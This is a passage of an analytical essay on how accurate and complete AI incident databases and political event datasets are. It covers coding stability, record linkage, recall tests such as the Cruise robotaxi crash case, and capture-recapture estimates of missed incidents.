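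In a second experiment, the team reversed the order of the entries in the fuller codebook without changing their wording. On a subset of 312 examples, 21.2% of the models' answers changed, but average accuracy barely moved, from 0.619 to 0.625. Two datasets coded with the same codebook could therefore score the same against human labels and still disagree on about one record in five. Database maintainers can find these unstable records by coding everything twice, with the entries in a different order the second time, and then have a person check the records whose codes change.

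The team also swapped the category names so that, for example, the definition of a protest appeared under the name MOBILIZE. Scores fell below 0.2. The models could have relied on the familiar names instead of the definitions, but the low scores could also result from contradictory instructions, because parts of the prompt still used the old names.

All four models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a leading model of late 2026 would probably do much better. The test is also easier than real coding in one respect. Every example contains an event between two known actors, so a model cannot make the VRA Reader's worst mistake, which was to find events where there were none.

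### Language models scored on AI incidents

A test sample should contain categories in their natural proportions, or the results need reweighting, as King and Lowe's did. *What Comes After Harm?* reports that GPT-4 Turbo was 87% accurate in identifying what organisations did after an incident. That figure comes from a balanced sample, with ten incidents in which each of ten kinds of action occurred and ten in which it did not. Most of these actions are uncommon in the full set of 1,060 incidents. For example, the model found compensation in only 6% (about 64).

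If the model wrongly reported compensation in 2% of the incidents that had none, about 20 of the 64 cases would be false, or nearly a third. A test with ten negative examples would probably not catch any of these errors. The 87% is good evidence that the model can apply the categories, but it does not show how many of the 64 cases are real.

The 79% for stakeholders, meaning who took the action, is a less strict measure. The team counted a partly correct list as half right and scored only the incidents in which the action had occurred. The model scored lowest, at 65%, on who had investigated an incident and who had removed content or products, and highest, at 93%, on who had discontinued a product. The low score on investigations matters to anyone studying whether regulators or journalists carry them out.

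De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues avoided the problem of balance by drawing 100 incidents at random before GPT-5 sorted the whole AIID into workplace incidents and others. GPT-5 classed 286 of the 1,256 incidents (23%) as workplace incidents. A random sample of 100 would contain only about 23 of these, so it gives only a rough estimate of precision and recall for workplace incidents. The team could have improved the estimate with King and Lowe's approach, by checking 100 incidents that the model accepted and 100 that it rejected, then weighting the results.

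Both tests concern labels for incidents that editors had already accepted. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.9717 for RiskNet comes closer to testing inclusion, since the task was to identify whether an article described an AI risk at all. The figure applies to the whole news stream only if the 2,000 labelled articles resemble that stream, including its many routine stories about share prices and product launches.

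### Whether errors cancel out in totals

Most people who use event data count events by week, month or country, and defenders of automated coding argue that individual mistakes matter much less in such totals. King and Lowe argue that the VRA Reader's false events are close to random and unrelated to anything an analyst would measure, so they waste information without biasing the results. Some waste is tolerable because a program can code millions of stories. Evidence on missed events supports this argument, because Lowe and King found no relation between how hostile an event was and how likely the program was to leave it unclassified.

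The argument holds for some uses, such as noticing that a country has had an unusually violent month. But even random errors affect comparisons when real events are few. If a monitor produces 40 false records of one kind of incident every month and the real number doubles from 10 to 20, the total goes from 50 to 60. An analyst would report a rise of 20% when the true rise was 100%.

Other errors are systematic from the start. King and Lowe's own results show that the program made the most violent events look somewhat milder than they were. The students did the same, so replacing the program with people would not have removed the bias. Lowe and King looked for a simple correction but found none, because the size of the error was not consistently related to the program's score.

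Errors can also be concentrated in certain places. By BBN's figures, 1,000 ICEWS records from Spanish-language news would include about 366 false ones, compared with 257 for English, so a comparison of Mexico with the United Kingdom would partly reflect translation quality. The Afghan records are a clearer example, because if coders tend to blame the Taliban when nobody knows who was responsible, adding another thousand reports will increase the Taliban's total without making it more accurate.

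Changes in accuracy over time are the greatest danger for AI incident databases, because people want to use them to follow trends and their methods change often. Suppose the invented monitor switches to a new model and keeps 1,080 clusters a month instead of 900, but its precision drops from 80% to 65%. The published count rises by 20%, while the number of real incidents in it falls from 720 to 702. The OECD's change of method in November 2024 could have had a similar effect in either direction, so a chart that spans that date should mark it.

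Multiplying the number of records by precision and dividing by recall gives an estimate of the number of real incidents in the corpus. For the first invented month, this is 900 × 0.80 / 0.86, or roughly 840. The estimate holds only if both rates come from the same period and kind of incident as the count. A fresh sample of 200 kept clusters after each change of model would be enough to reveal a fall in precision from 80% to 65% overall, but not in a category that makes up a tenth of the records, because only about 20 of the 200 would belong to it.

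## Deciding when two reports describe the same event

Multiplying a count by precision and dividing by recall gives a sensible estimate only if each record stands for a different incident. A monitor that keeps three news clusters about one crash will count three incidents, however accurately it classifies each cluster. Record linkage, deciding which reports or records describe the same event, can be hard even for a simple accident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two of the AIID's articles about the bear repellent accident in Amazon's warehouse. According to one headline, 54 workers were treated, and according to the other, 24 were sent to hospital. The figures are compatible because the other 30 were treated at the scene, but a program that compared casualty numbers could easily record two accidents.

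### Missed merges and wrong merges

Suppose five articles describe three accidents with self-driving taxis. Articles 1, 2 and 3 are about the same accident, involving a cyclist in Phoenix. Article 4 is about a pedestrian hit in Austin, and article 5 is about a different pedestrian hit there in the same week. As before, a second record of the same event counts as an error.

| Linkage | Records | Count | Precision | Recall |
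|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1+2+3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Missed merge | 1+2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| Wrong merge | 1+2+3, 4+5 | 2 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Both errors | 1+2, 3, 4+5 | 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the last row the total is correct, although one accident appears twice and another has disappeared.

Measuring recall also requires linkage, because someone has to decide whether a record matches an event on the reference list. When Wang and colleagues compared protest datasets, they counted a match if both datasets had a protest on the same day. Under that rule, two unrelated protests can match, and two records of the same protest fail to match if one dataset gives the date of the next morning's newspaper.

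Whether duplicates or wrong merges do more damage depends on how the database is used. An engineer looking for past failures of warehouse robots loses a few seconds on a duplicate, but may never find an accident that was wrongly merged into another. People who track trends have more reason to worry about duplicates, because incidents that stay in the news for months produce more of them. If 100 incidents happen every year, and the share with a second entry rises from 10% to 40% because more victims sue, the count rises 27%, from 110 to 140. Failing to match entries for the same incident across databases also distorts estimates of how many incidents all the databases missed, because those estimates depend on the overlap between them.

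### Duplicates in event data

Coding each sentence separately can turn a war anniversary into a new battle. It can also count a recent event twice, for example when a June article about peace talks mentions a battle in May. Wang and colleagues blame the lack of context for high rates of duplication, although they put duplicates at less than 20% of the events in ICEWS.

A common way to remove duplicates is to keep one record per actor pair, action and day. If ten newspapers report that rebels attacked the army on Monday, this rule deletes nine of the ten records. It works well enough for diplomacy, where it rarely matters whether one government criticised another once or twice in a day. It works less well for violence, because it merges Monday's rebel attacks in two distant provinces into one record, and it keeps a duplicate if one newspaper wrongly dates an attack to Tuesday.

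*Integrating Conflict Event Data* (Donnay, Dunford and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that also uses the place, called MELTT (Matching Event Data by Location, Time and Type). It automates combining several datasets, which researchers had previously done by hand. The user first decides how many kilometres and days apart two entries can be and could still describe the same event, then writes a table showing how the datasets' categories correspond, from the most specific level to the most general. If an entry has several possible matches within those limits, the software selects the one that agrees at the most specific level.

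The software's documentation, *MELTT*, demonstrates the method on three simulated lists of car crashes in Maryland, with 195 entries between them. The lists use different words for the same things, such as "Flip" in one and "Vehicle Rollover" in another. Comparing entries within 4 km and two days of each other, the software found 34 crashes that were in more than one list, 21 of them in all three. Removing 55 duplicates left 140 crashes. The software also flagged six entries that lasted several days and might match a crash on a single day, and left those for a person to decide.

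These results depend on the chosen limits, so the documentation recommends trying several. Users can also check a sample of the matches by hand. They see an entry with three candidates (the software's match and two nearby entries it rejected) and choose the right one, and the software calculates error rates from their choices. This tests for wrong merges better than for missed ones, because the sample contains only entries for which the software found a match.

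Donnay and colleagues used MELTT to combine four datasets, including ACLED and UCDP GED, for Nigeria in 2011, Libya in 2014 and South Sudan in 2015. They concluded that the combined data gave a more complete picture of the conflicts. The method would also suit crashes of self-driving cars, because each crash has a place and a date. But a chatbot's threat or a fake video often has no useful location, and incident databases may date such cases months late. When the sources name the AI system, that name could replace location in the matching.

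Wang and colleagues note that analysts have sometimes kept duplicate records as a sign of an event's importance and to improve models. An invasion that newspapers cover for a week probably matters more to a forecast than a skirmish that appears in one report. However, the number of reports measures press attention, which also depends on where journalists work and which victims interest their readers. A database can preserve this information without inflating its count of events if it makes one record per event and attaches all the reports to it, as the AIID does. Keeping the reports also makes a wrong merge easier to undo.

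### Grouping reports in AIM and DISC

After AIM's language models classify a new cluster of articles as an incident or hazard, the software converts the cluster's summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. It finds the ten existing entries with the most similar embeddings, and a language model decides whether the new cluster belongs with any of them. Ten candidates should be plenty for an unusual accident. But for a common type of incident, such as a scam that uses a celebrity's cloned voice, ten other scams could have more similar summaries than the correct entry, so the model would never compare the new cluster with the correct one.

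AIM adds articles to an entry for only four days, which covers the peak of media attention. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. If a chatbot user dies in March, the family sues in June and the company settles the following January, AIM could hold three entries for one death. The comparison with the ten nearest entries might catch the duplicates, but a summary of a settlement may not look much like a summary of a death.

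Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found far more entries than cases. Eight entries matched for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the team removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of matching entries rose nearly tenfold, but one and three cases are too few to establish a trend. The team does not report how many of the removed entries were duplicates, so the difference between entries and cases cannot be used to measure linkage errors alone.

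Allmendinger and colleagues had to link records across three databases when they built DISC. They did so in four main steps:

1. They joined records that shared an AIID identifier or a link to the same article.
2. They screened the remaining AIM events for actual harm, then grouped records dated within 45 days of each other whose titles and summaries used similar words, with rarer words counting for more. The similarity threshold was low (0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1), so these groups could contain several incidents.
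3. A language model divided each group into incidents. It joined reports of the same occurrence, of one continuing episode involving the same system and actor, or of a response to either. It kept apart separate occurrences of the same kind, and similar harms by different actors.
4. The model could not merge two records from the AIID or AIAAIC in the third step, because human editors had kept them separate. A second prompt compared likely duplicates among these in pairs, along with incidents that the grouping might have split. If the model judged a pair to be the same, it judged the pair twice more without seeing its first answer, and the majority decided.

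The model also had to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This rule makes sense for a corpus that people will search and correct. It is less clearly right for the paper's own results, which are mostly percentages of incidents, because a duplicated incident counts twice.

The 45-day limit also conflicts with DISC's definition of an incident, which includes later lawsuits and fines. If AIM has one entry for an injury and another for a lawsuit over it a year later, the two will be grouped only if they share an article or identifier, and the model cannot join entries in different groups. Since most of DISC's incidents come from AIM, some may be later developments in other incidents that DISC lists separately.

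### Suggesting the right incident to an AIID editor

Russo and colleagues tested whether machine-learning models that rank all the incidents by their similarity to a new report could help AIID editors find the incident the report belongs to. They used the October 2024 version of the database, which had 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, or 4.7 reports per incident. They trained the models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on 475 reports.

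| Method | Correct incident among the top three |
|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 58.4% |
| Word matching with added machine-written queries | 70.4% |
| Two models that read the report and incident together | 51.3% and 66.6% |
| Three models that compare embeddings | 97.4% to 98.2% |

The best model failed on about nine of the 475 reports. Its score fell to 77.2% when it was given only titles instead of the full text. The length of the text made little difference.

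Every report in the test belonged to an existing incident, so the test does not measure whether the software can recognise a new one. The software would suggest three existing incidents even for the first report of a new kind of failure. An editor can reject all three, but a fully automatic version would need a minimum similarity below which it creates a new incident. Raising that minimum would reduce wrong merges but cause more missed ones.

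The test was also easier than an editor's daily work. Editors write an incident's description after reading its reports, so some descriptions probably contain details from the reports in the test. When a new report arrives, the description can reflect only earlier ones. In another experiment, Russo and colleagues added the training reports in order of date, in five equal batches. The share of reports with the correct incident in the top three rose from 92.1% after the first batch to 95.3% after the last, with a dip to 88.3% in between. By the end, the model had about as much training data as in the main test but scored three points lower. The main test's 98.2% may therefore be somewhat optimistic, though even 95% would save editors a lot of searching.

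### What counts as one incident

Better software cannot settle disagreements about what counts as an incident, such as whether a lawsuit is separate from the accident that led to it. Event datasets treat the two as separate events because different people do different things on different days. The AIID and DISC treat them as one because they are meant to count harms. But if the accident injured one person and the lawsuit a year later reveals 500 more victims of the same system, filing the lawsuit under the original incident hides most of the harm. Making a new incident counts the first victim twice. Editors could keep one incident and add the lawsuit as a dated development, with a revised number of victims.

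The number of incidents in a wave of similar deepfakes can depend on who made them. Suppose 20 fake videos of a candidate appear in one week and nobody knows their source. Under DISC's rule for uncertain cases, they count as 20 incidents. If investigators later trace them all to one group running a single campaign, they count as one incident under the same rules. Paeth and colleagues add that journalists often merge individual fakes into a story about a wider campaign and leave out the details an editor would need to separate them.

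A faulty product can cause the same harm many times. One AIID incident is an American regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. It may overlap with entries for individual crashes without duplicating any of them, and Paeth and colleagues note that such reports often lack the technical details to tell the crashes apart. For a chatbot with millions of users, even a rare error can affect thousands of people, and nobody could write an entry for each case.

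Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate how many harms each entry represents. For chatbots and self-harm, the AIID has two entries for 2024, which represent one harm each, and 12 for 2025, which together represent between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the estimated harms for 2025 come from two entries, one about OpenAI's figures for users who show signs of suicidal thoughts and one about chatbot characters that seem designed to promote harm. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harms rose at least five-thousandfold, an increase that mostly reflects the publication of two large totals.

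Conflict researchers can avoid some of this trouble because their datasets often record the deaths in each event, so they can count either battles or deaths. AI incident databases could similarly have one field for the number of separate failures and another for the number of people harmed, with a range where the sources are vague. They could also link each entry to any wider campaign or product fault. An analyst could then count the Dutch benefits scandal as one incident or by the number of families, without the editors having to divide it into separate entries.

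## Testing how much of a well-documented episode the records recover

A record can match its source articles and have no duplicates, yet omit the most important fact. To find such gaps, a researcher needs a list of what happened, compiled from sources the dataset did not use. Douglass and colleagues built such lists for two international crises to test the recall of ICBe, their dataset of nested thoughts, speech and actions. They also devised a separate test of its precision.

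### Details that recur across many documents

No complete list of a crisis's events exists, so Douglass and colleagues start from the fact that every author has limited space and chooses details to suit the document. An encyclopedia entry, a government paper and a news report serve different purposes, so a detail that appears in all of them is probably central to the episode. The test has four steps:

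1. Collect a large and varied set of documents about the crisis, including timelines, journal articles, websites and government papers.
2. Use a language model to find sentences in different documents that seem to describe the same event, and group them into one detail.
3. Keep the details that appear in at least five documents, and write a short summary of each with an approximate date.
4. Check by hand whether each detail appears in ICBe, in the narratives from which ICBe was coded, and in other datasets.

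A dataset's recall is the share of the episode's details that it contains. The team plots recall against the number of documents that mention a detail, so a dataset that misses only obscure details looks better than one that misses widely reported ones. The most widely reported details appear dozens to hundreds of times as often as the rarest.

| Crisis | Documents | Details | Details in the source narrative |
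|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis (1962) | 2,020 | 51 | 17 (33%) |
| Crimea-Donbas (2014) | 971 | 30 | 23 (77%) |

ICBe contains nearly all the details in the narratives, so its coders missed little. The last column in effect measures source coverage, which limits what any coder could achieve. For Cuba, even a perfect coder would have recovered only a third of the details. *ICBeLLM* cannot show this limit because it measures a language model's recall against the human coding of the same narratives.

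The low figure for Cuba partly reflects a difference in scope. Many of the missing details are economic, such as Cuba's nationalisation of foreign businesses, and some predate the crisis. Their absence seriously limits the study of why the two superpowers came into conflict over Cuba, though it has little effect on the study of how they bargained in October 1962.

### How far the comparison with other datasets holds

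According to the abstract, ICBe has higher recall than existing datasets. But in the detailed results, ICBe beats every system except ICEWS, and Douglass and colleagues add that with so few details, the systems should count as statistically indistinguishable. The abstract should have included that caveat. Suppose two datasets differ on seven of the 30 Crimea details, and one of them has six of the seven. Seven coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight.

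The Cuban case also allows few useful comparisons with other datasets, because ICEWS begins in 1995 and Terrier, another automated dataset, in 1977. Only Historical Phoenix, which begins in 1945, goes back far enough to have recorded the crisis sentence by sentence from the news. It includes the nationalisations and some back-channel negotiations that ICBe lacks. But it was no more likely to contain the famous details than the obscure ones, which suggests that many of its matches occurred by chance.

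The recall test does not penalise false records, so a dataset with hundreds of thousands of events will match many details by luck, whatever its quality. When Douglass and colleagues examined four types of ICEWS event during the Crimea crisis, they found dozens of "sign formal agreement" records from articles that only discussed a trade deal between Ukraine and the European Union, after Ukraine had backed out of it. The records of military force showed roughly when the fighting began and who took part, but not any particular battle. ICEWS's good recall therefore does not mean that someone could reconstruct the crisis from its records.

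Counting documents also gives too much weight to facts that authors copy from one another. If 40 websites reprint one news agency's story, each detail gets 40 mentions from a single source. In almost every dataset, recall rises with the number of mentions, which Douglass and colleagues take as a sign of validity. The same pattern would appear if the datasets' sources and the 2,020 documents all repeated one popular version of the crisis.

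### Separating a missing field from a missing fact

The same lists can be used to test what kinds of information each dataset can record. Douglass and colleagues made this comparison, but they took the kinds of information from the ontology of their own dataset, ICBe, so ICBe was almost certain to do best. A list drawn from outside documents is a fairer basis for comparison.

When a dataset lacks a detail, a researcher can check whether the corpus mentioned it and, if so, whether the ontology has a place for it. If both are true, the coder missed it. The remedy depends on the cause, because recording a detail requires both a source that mentions it and a field to put it in, and adding one will not help if the other is missing.

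### Whether similar sentences have similar labels

Douglass and colleagues define precision as how correctly and usefully a set of events describes history, which is broader than the share of records that are correct. One older dataset describes the Cuban Missile Crisis as a blockade, a show of force and a stalemate, which is true but too vague to be precise in this sense.

Their automated test used embeddings, as AIM does to match entries. They replaced the names in every sentence of the ICBe narratives with a generic word and had a language model compute each sentence's embedding. For each label, they then took the median embedding of the sentences coders had given that label. Labels with similar meanings lay close together, and when software grouped nearby labels, the groups closely resembled the ICBe ontology.

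This pattern is good evidence that the coders did not apply labels carelessly, since random labels would not have produced it. But like agreement between coders, it cannot show that the labels are correct. If coders misread every promise of a certain kind as a threat, those sentences would still lie close together. The median also hides scattered mistakes, because a label's typical position may barely move even if a quarter of its sentences are mislabeled. And because the names were removed, the test cannot detect a record that swaps the United States and the Soviet Union.

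Douglass and colleagues judge from diagrams how well the groups match the ontology, and they give no score. They could have shuffled the labels to measure how well the groups would match by chance, then reported the difference between that and the actual match. They also print a sample of records beside the source text, which is a more direct check because readers can see whether each label fits.

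*What is Escalation?* (2024), which uses ICBe to study how crises develop, relies on agreement between coders instead. To maximise precision, it keeps only details reported by two experts or by one expert and a language model. Accepting the model as a second coder raised the number of events from 9,358 to 15,487. The paper claims this did not reduce quality, but agreement alone cannot show that.

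The embedding test would take little work to run on DISC, because each of its labels has a supporting quotation. Labels whose quotations were widely scattered in the embedding space might need a clearer definition.

### Fourteen details of the Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath.

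Few AI incidents have as many detailed accounts as this Cruise robotaxi crash. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the California Department of Motor Vehicles describes the crash and accuses Cruise of withholding part of what happened. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with another state regulator, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the report and the analysis into a single timeline. Press accounts from the first days include Reuters' *US agency, California gathering details of accident involving robot taxi and pedestrian* (2023) and CBS News' *Cruise defends safety record after woman pinned under self-driving taxi*. Fortune (2023) covered the later recall, and The San Francisco Standard covered the settlement in *Woman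 dragged by Cruise robotaxi gets over $8M settlement* (2024).

The table shows whether 14 details from these accounts appear in two records: the AI Incident Database's *Incident 726* and the OECD's *GM's Cruise Robotaxis Resume Testing after Pedestrian Crash Amid Origin Suspension* (2024), an entry in AIM. "Yes" means the detail is in the record's title, summary or labels. "Article" means it is only in a news report attached to the AIID record, and "explanation" means it is only in AIM's machine-written reasons for calling the event an incident.

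| Detail | Public by | Source | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crash happened on 2 October 2023 | early October 2023 | Reuters | yes | no |
| A human driver hit the pedestrian first | early October 2023 | Reuters | yes | explanation |
| That driver fled | early October 2023 | Reuters | article | no |
| The Cruise car also hit her | early October 2023 | Reuters | yes | yes |
| She was in critical condition | early October 2023 | CBS News | article | no |
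| The car dragged her about 20 feet | 24 October 2023 | California DMV | yes | explanation |
| It reached about 7 mph while doing so | 24 October 2023 | California DMV | article | no |
| California suspended Cruise's permit | 24 October 2023 | California DMV | yes | yes |
| Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software | 8 November 2023 | Fortune | no | no |
| The software had mistaken the crash for a side impact | January 2024 | Koopman | no | no |
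| Braking as soon as she entered its lane would have avoided hitting her | January 2024 | Koopman | no | no |
| A camera on the car showed her legs throughout | January 2024 | Koopman | no | no |
| Over 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed regulators | January 2024 | Cruise | no | no |
| Cruise paid the pedestrian $8–12 million | 2024 | The San Francisco Standard | yes | no |

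The AIID record itself has six of the 14 details, and the attached articles add three. The AIM entry has two, and its explanations add two more. A second AIM entry, the OECD's *Safety incidents raise concerns over Cruise and Waymo robo-taxis* (2024), combines the crash with a collision between a Waymo car and a cyclist in Phoenix, and it supplies none of the missing details. AIM may also have an entry from October 2023, which could change the result.

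These totals come from a short, hand-picked list, so they should not be read as scores. Adding ten technical details could easily lower both. The kind of detail that is missing is more informative. The AIID record covers what happened to the woman and to the company, but not why the car drove on. Its risk label, "lack of capability or robustness", is the same one that DISC gives the Amazon warehouse robot. An engineer would want to know that the software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact and pulled over when it should have stayed put, which is the behaviour the recall was meant to correct.

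The AIID has structured fields for the date, the company and the harmed party, but almost everything else has to go in the short description. The record has no label for withheld information, so a researcher could not use labels to find other cases in which a company kept facts from regulators. ICBe could represent this case as a thought (Cruise employees knew) that contains an action (the car dragged the pedestrian).

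AIM's gaps have a different cause. Its entry comes from articles published in July 2024, when GM shelved the Origin, a planned vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, and those articles mentioned the crash only as background. AIM's summary reads as though an Origin had hit the pedestrian. But Reuters had reported the day after the crash that the taxis then on the road had human controls and that Cruise was still seeking permission to deploy the Origin widely. Late articles can therefore also produce a poor record if they are mainly about something else.

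### What the first days' news left out

The earliest reports blamed the Cruise car alone, partly because the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had video of the Nissan hitting the woman. To correct the story, it showed reporters a 21-second clip that stopped just before its own car hit her. Reuters called the video "consistent with the company's statement", and CBS News and Good Morning America also used Cruise's footage and statement. SFist (2023) noted that Cruise would not release the video to the public.

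At 3:45 on the morning after the crash, a Cruise manager told colleagues that the car had moved again with the woman underneath. Quinn Emanuel found that the company still kept giving the media an incomplete account. Two weeks later, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation, the agency described the car as having stopped but still made contact with the pedestrian, Fortune (2023) reported. The DMV learned of the second movement from NHTSA, according to CalMatters (2023), and received the full footage on 13 October.

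A record made from the first Reuters report would contain four of the 14 details. It would also mislead readers about the cause by making the crash look like one that a human driver had caused and the taxi could not avoid. On the facts known on 3 October, an AIID editor could reasonably have decided that much the same harm would have happened without the AI system, and rejected the report. The dragging undermines that decision, because Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. Missing details can therefore keep an incident out of a database.

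A recall test based on the first few days' articles would have treated the car's hard braking as central and omitted the dragging, so a database could have had perfect recall without recording the dragging. Cruise counted 165 pieces of press coverage in the aftermath, but repetition in the press would not have revealed the omission.

Later accounts also share sources. Koopman's timeline relies on the two reports that Cruise commissioned, and The San Francisco Standard took the settlement figure from Fortune. AIM's July entry lists the same story, about GM stopping work on a vehicle without a steering wheel, under several outlets. AIM's software labelled most of these copies as describing an incident, but labelled one as complementary information. Anyone running the test on AI incidents should trace each detail to its origin and count each origin once.

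Independent accounts may contradict each other. The DMV maintains that the video it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise played or tried to play the full video, perhaps over a poor internet connection, but a forensic review could not establish which version the DMV saw. Koopman infers that Cruise's remote assistance staff knew of the dragging almost immediately, whereas Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. The table omits both points because its yes-or-no entries cannot represent a dispute.

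Early news can also exaggerate an AI system's role. In August 2023 San Francisco's fire department said two stalled Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance and contributed to a patient's death. That claim is still in the title of the OECD's *Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco* (2023). According to the revised description in the AI Incident Database, a city bus driven by a person had hit the patient, and city officials said the delay did not contribute to his death.

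### Which AI incidents have enough accounts

Few AI incidents could meet the threshold of five documents per detail using only the articles in the AI Incident Database. The average incident has fewer than five reports. Uber's fatal crash in Arizona has 25, but the Cruise collision has four, three of which are about the settlement, and the ambulance case has two. Another incident, in which as many as ten Cruise cars stalled and blocked traffic in San Francisco, appears to have only one, a newspaper report.

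A researcher can look beyond the database only if other accounts exist. Car crashes are unusually well documented because police and regulators investigate them and the vehicles record data. A scam that uses a cloned voice may leave only one local news story. When a family sues a chatbot company over a death, 50 newspapers may cover the case, but if they all rely on the family's legal complaint, they amount to one account. A biased credit-scoring system may be known only through the journalist who uncovered it.

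The test is therefore limited to incidents that people have examined closely, which databases probably record better than the rest. A good result would thus show little about obscure incidents, though a poor one would suggest problems across the whole database. Twenty incidents with published official investigations would still be enough for a useful trial. Someone who had not seen the database entries would list the details in each investigation report, and two others would check the entries against that list as they stood a week, six months and two years after the incident. The repeated checks would show whether editors add what investigators find or leave the first account unchanged.

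## Comparing datasets to estimate what all of them miss

A database is least likely to miss the incidents that investigators have studied closely. To estimate how many obscure incidents are missing, researchers can compare two databases that different people compiled. The less the databases overlap, the more incidents both have probably missed. Statisticians can estimate how many from the size of the overlap, but someone first has to work out why the databases differ, because missed events are only one possible reason.

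### How far event datasets agree

Wang and colleagues compared four datasets that all record protests. Besides ICEWS and GDELT, they used the Gold Standard Report (GSR), which the non-profit MITRE Corporation codes by hand from newswires in Latin America, and SPEED, a University of Illinois dataset that people and software code together. They expected the counts to rise and fall together even if the totals differed, but the link was weak:

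| Datasets | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDELT and GSR | average correlation across Latin America | 0.222 |
| ICEWS and GSR | average correlation across Latin America | 0.229 |
| ICEWS and GDELT | average correlation across Latin America | 0.317 |
| SPEED and GDELT | protests on the same day | 17.2% |
| SPEED and ICEWS | protests on the same day | 10.3% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of counts rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they had no linear relationship. A value of 0.222 means that one set accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. GDELT's higher match rate with SPEED doesn't show that it is the better dataset, because a dataset with more records will include protests on more days and so match more often by chance.

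False records are probably not the main reason for the disagreement. About 80% of ICEWS's filtered protest records described real protests, compared with about half of GDELT's, yet the two datasets matched the hand-coded GSR almost equally poorly.

Low coverage alone can produce correlations this small. Suppose the number of protests in a country averages 10 a day and varies only by chance, and two datasets without any false records each catch a random 30% of them. Their daily counts will have a correlation of 0.3. (For other catch rates, the correlation is the square root of their product.) If the country instead alternates between days with no protests and days that average 20, the correlation rises to about 0.8, because both datasets record far more on the busy days.

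This fits what Wang and colleagues found. Agreement improved when protests surged, as in Venezuela in early 2014, and when the researchers compared counts by week or month instead of by day. Longer periods also help because a protest that one dataset dates to Monday and another to Tuesday usually falls in the same week. Correlations were stronger for countries that the Western press covers more, such as Brazil. An analyst who wants to know whether unrest surged in a given month could therefore use either automated dataset, but the two would give quite different lists of protests for a given day.

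### Disagreements that are not misses

There are four reasons why a record might have no match in another dataset, and only one of them is a miss:

| Reason | Example | Remedy before estimating |
|---|---|---|
| The record is false | a planned march that never took place | delete it |
| The other dataset's rules exclude the event | Uber's cars running red lights, an incident for the AIID but a hazard for the OECD | leave such events out of both lists |
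| Both datasets have the event, but nobody matched the records | one dates a chatbot death to March, the other to the lawsuit in June | join the records |
| The other dataset missed the event | a local protest that its sources did not report | keep it |

The correlations reflect all four reasons together. The ICEWS team wanted strategic interactions, often between states, while the GSR team wanted local events, so a roadblock by farmers could be missing from ICEWS without anyone having made a mistake. To separate the reasons, researchers could draw 100 unmatched records from each dataset and investigate each one. This would take a few days and be more useful than another correlation.

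### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture-recapture is a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch some of the fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a third of the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably contains about a third of all the fish in the lake. For events, each dataset takes the place of a catch. With *n*₁ events on one list, *n*₂ on the other and *m* on both, the estimated total is

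*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*

This is the Petersen estimator, according to the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling*.

Suppose one list has 300 AI incidents, another has 500, and 100 are on both. The second list has a third of the first list's incidents, so it probably has about a third of all incidents, which makes 1,500 in total:

| | On the second list | Not on the second list | Total |
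|---|---|---|---|
| On the first list | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Not on the first list | 400 | 800 (estimated) | 1,200 |
| Total | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The two lists together contain 700 different incidents, so about 800 of the estimated 1,500 are on neither. Chance alone would give a 95% range of roughly 1,300 to 1,700 for the total, but errors in the lists can throw the estimate off by much more.

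- **Missed matches.** If half the true matches go unrecognised, the lists seem to share only 50 incidents and the estimate doubles to 3,000. Reliable record linkage therefore matters more here than for a simple count, which would rise only from 700 to 750.
- **False records.** If a fifth of each list is false and the false records never match, the real lists have 240 and 400 incidents and the correct estimate is 960. The formula still gives 1,500.
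- **Different rules.** If 200 incidents on the second list are near misses, which the first list excludes, the comparable lists have 300 incidents each and the estimate should be 900.

Even perfect lists must meet two further conditions, which the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2015) describes in its work on undocumented homicides. The lists must be independent, meaning that an event's presence on one doesn't change its chance of being on the other. Every event must also have the same chance of appearing on a given list.

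In 2015 Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan proposed using the method on event data taken from the news. The Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News* explains that they were concerned about underreporting and wanted to estimate the true number of events. Their two lists came from two news agencies. One team can code both agencies' reports with the same codebook, which avoids the differences in rules between finished datasets. But it is hard to believe that the agencies are independent, because both will send reporters to a large demonstration in the capital, and neither may have anyone in a small provincial town.

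### Why lists of newsworthy events overlap too much

The press is more likely to report large and violent events, and its coverage also varies with a country's type of government, according to research cited in *Unreported Realities*. Foreign journalists depend on local fixers, who influence where they can go. Two agencies that hire the same fixers could easily miss the same events.

Suppose there are really 2,000 incidents, of which 200 are striking enough for wide coverage. Within each group, the two lists are independent:

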